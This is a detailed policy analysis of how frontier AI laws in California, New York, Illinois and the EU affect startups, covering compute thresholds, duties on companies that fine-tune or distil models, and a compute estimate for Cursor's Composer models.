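The right has limits. Developers can withhold trade secrets, and the duty doesn't apply to free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk. A startup that downloads a small open model may therefore have to find out for itself what the model was trained on. The documentation also describes a model before anyone has adapted it, so it is less reliable for a version the startup has heavily fine-tuned.

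High thresholds contribute little to this benefit. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models well below 10^25 FLOP, including many that small companies train. A startup that only buys models gains from this low threshold because more of its suppliers have to give it documentation. But a startup that trains a modest model of its own has to write some documentation itself.

### Written rules and improvised ones

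Supporters argue that if a frontier law isn't passed now, a worse one will probably be written in a hurry after a disaster. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the choice was between developing AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". According to The Decoder, Clark warned Sacks against the kind of restrictive approach that he thinks followed a failure to regulate nuclear power sensibly. Mowshowitz told SB 1047's opponents that they would like the bill that followed a catastrophe "a hell of a lot less".

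Events in 2026 gave this argument some support, even though there was no catastrophe. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which helped prompt the British government to study what losing the best American models would cost, according to Fortune. The administration also managed the launch of a new OpenAI model, as Constantin reports. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes two opponents of Anthropic's approach to regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, both analysts at free-market think tanks, who objected to the escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy". A London startup that had built its product on Fable 5 could not have used a statute to prepare for the restriction.

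But SB 53 had been in force for five months by then, and it didn't stop Washington from acting. A clear law makes access more predictable only if it also limits what officials can do outside it. Anthropic's draft bill would do that, as Stanciuc describes it, by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model and barring any other agency or official from suspending one. This provision would give startups a more dependable supply of models, but it is also one of those that angered safety advocates most, because it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

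### The reply to the capture charge

Clark replied to Sacks by pointing to thresholds that protect startups. According to Gizmodo, he also said on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation. Amodei was franker about the politics, telling KQED that he liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies because Anthropic wanted to avoid even being "accused of stifling competition".

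The behaviour of other large companies supports Clark. Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, Mowshowitz notes, which is odd if the bill would have protected them from competition. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly before it passed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning to investors in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the rules the company advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Such documents list almost anything that might go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought the rules might slow its growth, but not that it expected them to slow it much.

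Clark compared safety disclosure to product labels, and Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, makes a similar comparison with restaurants. They must follow more safety rules than federal law imposes on AI developers, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier, but thinks the public is better off with the rules. Restaurant rules cover the smallest cafés too, so an AI law that exempts small companies should harm competition even less.

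The comparison with restaurants favors the argument, however, because opening a restaurant takes little capital. Aircraft manufacturing, another of Clark's examples, is closer to frontier AI in cost, and two companies build most of the world's large airliners, though that doesn't show that safety rules caused the concentration. Amodei thinks AI concentrates economic power anyway, because of the computing it needs. If he is right, it will be hard to tell whether a shortage of new frontier developers comes from the rules or from the price of chips.

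Sacks has since allowed that Anthropic may be acting from conviction, but he maintains that its policies create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). High thresholds answer this objection for application startups, which aren't trying to enter the frontier market. They answer it less well for a young laboratory, which takes on the full set of duties just as it becomes a serious competitor. If those duties took 2% of its research budget, as in the example above, the barrier would be low, but nobody yet knows what Anthropic's proposals would cost.

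Exemptions also don't help a small company when a rule directly strengthens its larger rivals. Anthropic's framework would create channels for covered developers to report distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) to the government and one another. Anthropic presents this as a defence against theft, but distillation is also one of the cheaper ways to build a capable small model. A startup that relied on it could face a coordinated response from several suppliers, even though the framework placed no duties on the startup.

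Another reason for suspicion is that Anthropic has helped shape the rules. It proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption, was behind many of SB 1047's last amendments, and drafted its own federal bill. Its reputation for safety also helps it win business customers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, so it may gain from laws that make buyers pay more attention to safety. Some people who want regulation share this suspicion. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

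The thresholds also don't protect startups from the decisions of larger companies. Mowshowitz concedes that SB 1047 could have hurt startups indirectly, by stopping the release of a frontier model or its parameters, or perhaps by slightly reducing large companies' interest in buying startups. He accepts the first harm because he thinks a developer that can't release a model with reasonable care shouldn't release it. A founder who had planned a product around that model would still have to find another model.

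## The case for regulating some companies that modify models

Some researchers think a few startups should have regulatory duties, because a company that modifies a powerful model can make it more dangerous. By contrast, the investors who oppose frontier laws and the politicians who write them both say they want to spare startups. The fullest version of the researchers' argument is in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

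They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies somebody else's foundation model. The term excludes companies that use a model unchanged, but it covers more than fine-tuning. Writing software that turns a model into an agent also counts, so a startup can be a downstream developer without changing the model's parameters.

### Why rules on the original developer may fail

Modifying a model can weaken its safeguards. Research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can undo safety training at low cost while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. A company can also weaken the safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes on ordinary, harmless data. Even if the original developer met all its legal duties, its test results no longer apply to the model people are using.

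A modification can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues, whose work the paper relies on here, measured how much extra training compute would produce the same gain as cheap improvements made after training. Most of the improvements raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is below a third of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. An improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would make it score like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, though its actual compute would have barely changed.

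There is little evidence that modified models have caused harm outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. They think people probably made some deepfakes with modified image models, but they can't confirm it.

### Duties on the company that modifies the model

Lawmakers could directly regulate companies that modify models. The lightest duties would be to register with a regulator and update the model's documentation. Heavier ones would be to test the modified model and replace any safeguards the company had altered. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. The EU already has a rule like this for some uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company takes on the duties of an AI system's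 provider if it changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, and that the original provider must cooperate.

Williams and colleagues accept much of the investors' case against direct duties, including that compliance costs could keep small companies out of the market. They add that some companies might ignore the rules because they don't expect to be caught. If many more companies had to write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use), there might not be enough specialists to write them or officials to check them. And a startup that fine-tunes a model through an API may be unable to find or fix a problem it has caused.

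### Duties on the original developer

The alternative is to make the original developer limit what others can do to its model. The developer might have to test how modifications could raise risk, vet customers who want to fine-tune, monitor what they do and cut off those who break the rules. Several large developers already do some of this. A legal standard could help startups, which would no longer have to follow different restrictions for each supplier.

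But such a duty can restrict what a startup may do without applying to the startup itself. How much it restricts the startup depends on the type of limit. One of the paper's examples would stop customers from fine-tuning with more than 10% of the model's original training compute unless the developer made additional checks. That limit would hardly affect a startup that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, which would need about 750 times as many tokens to reach it.

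Limits on data would affect some startups much sooner. In another example, the developer must watch for customers fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and revoke their access if it finds any. A vaccine startup could have trouble with this rule, because Williams and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate such data from general biology data. The developer would also have good reason to be too strict, since it could face a penalty for accepting a dangerous customer but would lose only one small account by turning away a harmless one.

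The startup might first encounter the law in its supplier's contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's advice on the EU's AI Act, considers modifications too small to make the startup itself a regulated developer, which under the Commission's guidelines usually means less than a third of the original compute. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible for keeping the model's documentation accurate. Since the Act doesn't require the startup to tell the developer anything, Orrick recommends that the developer's contract include:

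- limits on the kinds of fine-tuning allowed;
- prompt reports of any modification, with enough documentation for the developer to comply;
- a right to audit the startup;
- repayment of the cost of updating the developer's disclosures;
- compensation for any fine the developer receives because the startup broke its obligations.

The last of these could bankrupt a small company, because fines under the Act can reach €15 million or more. The list is advice to developers and isn't evidence of how common such clauses are, but it illustrates how a duty on a large company can become paperwork and financial risk for its customers.

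Upstream duties are also hard to enforce. If the developer's controls fail, the regulator may have no power over the company that modified the model. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company from doing. Monitoring customers might require storing their chat logs for long periods. No developer can foresee every modification, and many of the controls are impractical for open-weight models. According to Orrick, a developer whose licence limits modification could lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, although the Commission allows proportionate safety terms.

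### Voluntary guidance and tort law

Governments could instead publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues would advise downstream developers to choose models with good documentation and a clear use policy, to report incidents, and to assess, before release, any modification they suspect has raised risk. A template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) is stricter and includes a new safety check after any fine-tuning, with at least a spot check of key scenarios. A spot check might take a small startup a day. Companies can ignore guidance, and those with the fewest resources are likely to. But guidance may not stay entirely voluntary, since courts could use it to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

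That is the usual standard in tort law, under which people can sue those who harm them. Governments could clarify how it applies to companies that modify models. Lawmakers wouldn't have to predict every risk, and companies would pay only for harm that had happened. But victims know much less about a model than the companies behind it, so they may struggle to prove that one of them was careless. Courts also develop new rules slowly, which weakens the incentive to prevent harm in the meantime.

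The EU is about to make some of these cases easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to software and AI systems placed on the market after December 9, 2026 (Product Law Perspective, 2026), and doesn't require proof of carelessness. Courts will also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A company that substantially modifies a product may count as its manufacturer, but only for defects that come from the modification (Gibson Dunn, 2026).

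Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that this law covers only death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. A victim of discrimination or defamation has to rely on national law, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have helped with such claims. They also stress that a company's size generally does not affect its liability.

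### Which companies would have duties

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance as the minimum. They also expect that regulation of the original developers "will be necessary" and should require them to plan for modifications. They are less sure about direct duties on downstream developers. They say governments should first look for harm from modified models, and add such duties only if guidance and upstream rules are not enough.

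If that happens, they suggest selecting companies with these questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the company that modified it has no duties.
2. Did the company intentionally or knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If it didn't, does it have other reasons to believe that its modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it also has duties.

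Reasons for concern under the last question include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in dangerous fields, and heavy use of compute. The paper suggests a very high starting point for compute, such as 10% of the threshold the law uses to cover original models. Under the states' threshold, that would be 10^25 FLOP. A company fine-tuning a model with a trillion active parameters would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach it.

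A selected company would have to register, describe what it had changed and what it planned to do with the model, and show that it had kept the risk acceptable. Most application startups would not be selected. For example, a startup that fine-tuned a frontier model to summarize contracts would answer yes to the first question and no to the others.

The authors combine several tests because each simple criterion has a serious flaw. The table gives some of the trade-offs they identify.

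| Criterion | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or number of employees | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes to safeguards; a company can stop just below the limit |
| Type of data used | Targets some of the riskiest fine-tuning | Hard to separate dangerous data from ordinary science |
| Gain in capability | Good guide to some risks | Requires testing after the modification |
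| Compute used to train the original model | Larger models are usually more capable | Ignores what the modifier did |

The state laws' revenue test, which protects small companies, would work badly here because a small company can weaken a model's safeguards as easily as a large one. Companies can also change their methods to avoid a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so it could argue that it hadn't substantially modified the system, even if the effect were the same.

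Because of the first question, a law with the states' threshold would not cover the model in the earlier example, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then greatly improved. The authors accept this gap. They acknowledge that such a model might in theory be dangerous, but they want duties on downstream companies to support the existing rules without extending them to more models.

Hacker and Holweg would cover more startups. They would keep the Commission's compute test but add a structured check of who might be harmed and how. A company that modifies a model would have duties if this check found major risks, even if the company had used little compute. Their examples include fine-tuning a car insurance model on biased data, and a chatbot that falsely accuses people of crimes after training on news reports. These are everyday risks for application startups and have little to do with the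 catastrophes that frontier laws address. To limit the burden, they propose lighter duties than an original developer's, with templates and simplified checks for small companies.

### Chemicals and food

Other industries also have suppliers whose customers can turn an ordinary product into a dangerous one. In the EU, sellers of certain chemicals used in explosives, such as ammonium nitrate, must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious or unusually large purchases. American makers of food additives must tell food producers how to stay within safe limits. EU food law requires every business to know who supplied its products and which businesses received them, so that officials can trace contaminated ingredients.

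Williams and colleagues suggest equivalents for AI. Developers could vet customers who want to modify a model significantly and publish safe limits for those changes, and downstream developers could keep records of the original model and what they changed.

The chemical example fits a model behind an API fairly well, because the developer can check the account holder and cut off access. It fits open-weight models badly, because a buyer who uses up a sack of fertilizer has to buy more, while anyone can copy a downloaded model any number of times without another sale for the supplier to inspect. Quantity is also a poor warning sign, since a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to weaken safeguards. This would also make it harder to set a safe limit for fine-tuning than for an additive.

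The food rule on tracing products differs from the others because it applies to every business in the chain, including small ones. It is a precedent for placing a light duty directly on startups. A startup could comply with an AI version of the rule by keeping a short record of which model it started from, what data it added and when. Keeping this record would cost far less than preparing a safety case.

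### Too many companies to supervise

Williams and colleagues raise the objection that no regulator could keep track of all these companies. Downstream developers range from hobbyists to multinationals, and the paper cites more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026)) reports that the number had more than tripled, to 3.03 million, by September 2026. Alibaba says that its Qwen models alone have more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune (2026)), while *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, or one for about every 84,000 models on the site.

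Many of these people seem to pay little attention to the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million description pages for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, and found that only 1,394 made relevant references to the AI Act. Most of those made brief statements about compliance or responsibility, and some passed responsibility to users. The other publishers may not have broken the law, since many may have no duties under it and some may handle compliance elsewhere. But a regulator that relied on publishers to report their own modifications would probably hear from very few.

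The paper proposes supervising only a small group. Its first question would probably exclude most of the models on Hugging Face, because few people publish versions of models large enough for frontier laws. The remaining companies would still have to decide for themselves whether the rule covered them. Criminals wouldn't register, and a startup that weakened safeguards by accident, which the paper treats as a real danger, might not know that it should. The rule would be more useful after someone discovered a dangerous modification, because the regulator could then act against the company responsible.

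Waiting for evidence of harm before adding these duties makes sense for deepfakes, which appear one at a time and leave victims who can complain. Waiting is riskier for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence might be an attack.

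## When fine-tuning makes a startup a regulated developer

Williams and colleagues would wait for evidence of harm before placing duties on companies that modify models, but the EU already imposes some. Most startups use far too little compute for these duties to apply, though the coding startup Cursor appears to have used enough. In California, New York and Illinois, it is unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes a very large model must also count the compute its supplier used.

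### How SB 1047 treated modified models

The rules on fine-tuning changed several times in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft let developers claim an exemption before training if they could show that a model wouldn't have hazardous capabilities, even after others had modified it. But the exemption was only for a model "that is not a derivative model", according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. A startup that fine-tuned somebody else's model therefore couldn't use the exemption, and the wording left it unclear whether the startup needed one.

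Later in 2024, a California Assembly committee analysis described a bill that defined "post-training modification" very broadly. The definition included giving a model access to tools or data and combining it with other software, as nearly every application startup does. These changes alone didn't create a new regulated model. A company did that only if it fine-tuned a model the bill already covered, using more than a threshold amount of compute. From 2027 a new state agency would have chosen the threshold, so a founder in 2024 couldn't have known what it would eventually be.

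The amended bill was more precise. Responsibility for a model passed to the company that fine-tuned it only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as Mowshowitz explains in his guide. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion active parameters would take about 5 trillion tokens to use that much compute. If the company rents chips for $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and reaching the compute threshold costs about $42 million. At those prices, a startup could have spent four times the dollar threshold and the original developer would still have been responsible.

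Critics of SB 1047 wanted a developer's responsibility for its model to end much sooner than the bill did, as soon as anybody fine-tuned the model. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz replies that this is close to wanting no rules on open models at all, because a developer could add safety measures that are trivial to undo. The dispute was about large developers' liability, but its outcome also decided how much fine-tuning a startup could do before the bill applied to it.

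### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places the duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", but doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) propose that this happens only if the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change.

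For ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model, compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so a startup crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed threshold would treat a startup that adapts a large model more strictly than one that makes the same changes to a small model.

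If a startup doesn't know how much compute its supplier used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the European Commission replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a startup that knows a model's size and roughly how many tokens it was trained on can usually avoid the fixed threshold.

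A startup that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the startup must notify the Commission and meet the full set of heavier duties for such models.

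A startup that builds on an open-source model gets the open-source exemptions only if it releases its own version freely, including the parameters. If it instead sells access to that version through its own servers, it would have to write the technical documentation that the original developer may have been able to skip.

When a startup fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who modified the model, because the startup chooses the data but the developer runs the training and keeps the parameters. The Commission would decide case by case, and its guidelines suggest that control of the parameters may be an important factor. Control of the parameters would usually make the developer responsible.

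The Commission doesn't expect to cover many startups. It writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and a spokesperson told The Stack for its article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". But the guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission may change the test as companies use more compute for modifications.

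Orrick also reads EU product guidance to mean that a company that markets a modified model under its own name may become the provider, however little compute it used. This would cover far more startups than the one-third rule, because many give their fine-tuned models a new name. But the Commission's own statements tie the change of provider to the size of the modification, which is evidence against Orrick's reading.

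### Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens, or roughly 750 million English words, takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The table compares both runs with the EU's thresholds.

| EU line | Compute | Run on 1 billion tokens | Run on 100 billion tokens |
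|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.02% of the line | 2% of the line |
| Fallback for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Fallback for other models | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3% | 126% |

The smaller run is far below every threshold, even though it uses more text than most startups own. The larger run crosses only the lower fallback threshold. Crossing it wouldn't matter for Llama 3, because anyone can estimate the model's training compute from the number of training tokens Meta has published. The startup would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of that compute.

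If another developer releases a model of the same size but doesn't disclose how many tokens it was trained on, the startup can count the parameters but may be unable to estimate the training compute. Its fine-tuning limit would then fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion, which is 63 times as strict.

The AI Act only partly solves this problem. According to the European Commission, developers must include the compute they used in the documentation they prepare for the authorities. The list of what they must give downstream companies doesn't mention compute. A startup that trains on tens of billions of tokens should therefore ask its supplier for the figure in writing.

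It should also keep a record of its own training. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether a company has to add up successive modifications, and advises companies to track them. If modifications are counted together, a startup that trained this second model on 10 billion new tokens a month would cross the lower fallback in the eighth month.

### When the original developer excludes Europe

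A startup can also become a provider in the EU without training anything. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to an American startup, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider, even though the developer never sold it in Europe. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the startup becomes the provider.

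This could burden the startup more than the one-third rule does. The Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but here the startup may not have modified anything, and the guidelines make it the provider of the whole model. It would have to describe training another company did and summarize data it had never seen. The open-source exemptions probably wouldn't help, because a licence that excludes Europe doesn't let everyone use and distribute the model, as the Commission requires.

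Few startups are likely to choose this position, since selling the product in Europe would usually also break the supplier's terms. A founder who doesn't read the licence could still end up in it by accident. The rule may also make some models less useful to startups with European customers, if developers exclude the EU to avoid the Act.

### Whose compute counts in the American states

California, New York and Illinois have no one-third rule. Two definitions in their laws determine whether a startup that modifies a model is covered. New York and Illinois copied both definitions from California's SB 53, and Counsel Stack reprints them.

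A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use", at least 10^26 operations of computing power to train it. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

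Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^21. If the original run counts toward the startup's total, the startup has trained a frontier model. If only the startup's own computing counts, it has used one hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has to count the original developer's compute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, concludes that the statute "seems to say yes". *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, argues instead that companies that fine-tune other people's models have no obligations, because the person who trained the model, "not someone else", must have used the computing power. In the comments, a reader quoted the counting rule and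 asked why the original training run wouldn't be included.

Law firms have mostly not said whether fine-tuning makes a startup a regulated developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That should reassure a startup that calls a model through an API, but the list doesn't mention fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

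The narrower reading fits the text better. A frontier model by definition already exceeds 10^26 operations, so the words about what the person "has used" would add nothing if the supplier's compute counted too. On this reading, the counting rule still stops large developers from treating a new version as a small model when they release it after a short period of extra training, as they often do. The wider reading could also lead to the strange result that anyone who paid a few hundred dollars to fine-tune a frontier model through an API had "initiated the training" of one.

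Even on the wider reading, a startup might not be covered if its version is specialized enough. The law applies only to foundation models, which must be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model fine-tuned only to sort invoices arguably no longer qualifies as a foundation model, but a general assistant with a new personality does.

If the law did cover a startup with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup would have only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalties under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Most startups would therefore need only a lawyer's opinion and perhaps a page of documentation to deal with the uncertainty. It matters more for a big company outside the AI industry, such as Curl's example, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might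 technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue would subject it to the heavier duties.

Airbnb would first have to find out whether the Qwen model was above the threshold. Curl notes that Alibaba didn't disclose the compute it used, which makes the law hard for companies and regulators to apply. He also warns that under the narrower reading, application companies such as Cursor, the legal AI startup Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could offer models close to the frontier with little oversight, because they had fine-tuned an open-weight model instead of training their own. He suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but it could include some of the startups.

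California could settle the matter by changing SB 53's definitions. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, and the first report is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026 (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

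The instructions for this review favour startups. The department's recommendations should make "frontier developer" apply to companies "who are themselves at the frontier" (Counsel Stack). A startup that adds a thousandth of a percent to another company's training run is hardly at the frontier. The department must also consider whether a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, if the law will cover it (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A startup can't know this when the answer depends on a number its supplier keeps secret.

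New York could act sooner, because its law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. Cooley notes that California's law does not grant similar power.

*More on SB 53* also raises the reverse problem. If someone else heavily modifies a frontier model, the original developer might have to update its transparency report for a version it knows nothing about. The post proposes adding a sentence to rule this out. The risk seems small under the wording New York adopted. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must issue a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version, and the original developer doesn't deploy a version that someone else made and released.

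### The distillation clause that New York dropped

Distillation, or training a model on a larger model's answers, lets a company get much of the larger model's ability without modifying it. The resulting model can be smaller, with new parameters, and take only modest compute to train, so a law that counts only that compute may not cover it.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the original RAISE Act. The act's definition of a frontier model included any model distilled from another frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act defined distillation broadly, as using a larger model "or its output" to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Startups often do this, for example by training a small, cheap model on a frontier model's answers to customers' questions.

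The $5 million minimum would have excluded nearly all of them. At the chip prices assumed above, it buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 75 trillion tokens. The original act also limited its duties to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to the National Law Review. A startup that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have made a frontier model without becoming a regulated developer.

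Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into a copy of SB 53* that lawmakers included the clause so that the act would cover a company like China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models this way. When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the act with California's wording, one of Lapowsky's sources complained, "They just let China off the hook." The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the clause.

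The EU also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. But if the smaller model's developer generates training data that it doesn't publish, the compute used to generate that data counts toward the systemic-risk threshold, including the compute spent on answers it discards. Curl thinks California may eventually have to count the larger model's compute, because a developer could otherwise train a giant model privately and release only a distilled version. He concedes that such a rule would be hard to apply. A startup would again need a compute figure that its supplier keeps secret, this time for a model the startup had never downloaded.

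### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, is an example of a startup that used more compute for its own training than its supplier did. In March 2026 it released a programming model called Composer 2. After users found references to Kimi in it, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model came from Kimi K2.5.

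Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains where the rest of the compute went. Cursor first continued Kimi's general training on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on a scale far beyond ordinary fine-tuning, rewarding the model for successful attempts at realistic programming tasks. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor started again from the same Kimi model and did more of this training. Its own training made up 85% of the compute for that version, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

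These shares make it possible to estimate the totals. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters on each token. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2, which is the same size, on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure is a minimum for K2.5 because it leaves out any training Moonshot added for the newer version. If it is a quarter of Composer 2's total, that total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 9 × 10^24. If it is 15% of Composer 2.5's total, that total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 1.7 × 10^25. The table applies each rule to Composer 2.5.

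| Rule | Relevant figure for Composer 2.5 | Would the rule cover Cursor? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as amended (vetoed) | Original model about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No; the original model was too small for the bill to cover |
| EU, more than a third of the original compute | Cursor's training about 5.7 times the original | Yes, if Composer is a general-purpose model |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, over 10^25 FLOP | Total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably, on the same condition, though Cursor could contest it |
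| State laws, counting all compute | Total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No; a fifth of the threshold |
| State laws, counting only Cursor's compute | About 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Original RAISE Act's distillation clause | Kimi K2.5 well below 10^26 FLOP | No, unless Cursor also distilled a frontier model |

The result for the one-third rule is robust to how compute is counted. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, and it's debatable how much of that counts toward the EU's threshold. But Cursor would stay below the threshold only if less than about 6% of its own compute counted. When the Commission published the rule, it wrote that few modifications might meet it at first, but eight months later Composer 2 exceeded the threshold about ninefold.

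It is less certain whether the Composer models count as systemic-risk models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who reuses existing parameters must include the compute that went into them, which brings both models above 10^25 FLOP. Composer 2 is so close to that threshold that a modest error in the estimate could mean it falls below. Cursor could also argue that its models don't match the most advanced ones, but that would be harder because its own report calls Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model".

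Cursor's best defence is that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission accepts that some models above 10^23 FLOP lack significant generality, and Cursor describes Composer as a specialized model for software engineering. But Composer started from a general model, and writing software involves planning, reading documents and answering questions in ordinary language. Keeping the model inside its own editor wouldn't exempt Cursor, because the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a product sold in the EU.

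Cursor is an unusual startup whose annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, according to Digital Applied, so it can afford to write a summary of its training data. A company with 20 employees would struggle to pay for as much training as Cursor does. The EU rule covers Cursor because it is doing work that only model developers used to do.

Cursor's next model may bring it under the American laws too. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model will take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the states' threshold. Whether its supplier's compute counts would then no longer matter, because the original training run would be partly Cursor's own. If Digital Applied's revenue figure is right, Cursor also has more than $500 million in annual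 revenue, so it would have the heavier duties of a large frontier developer.

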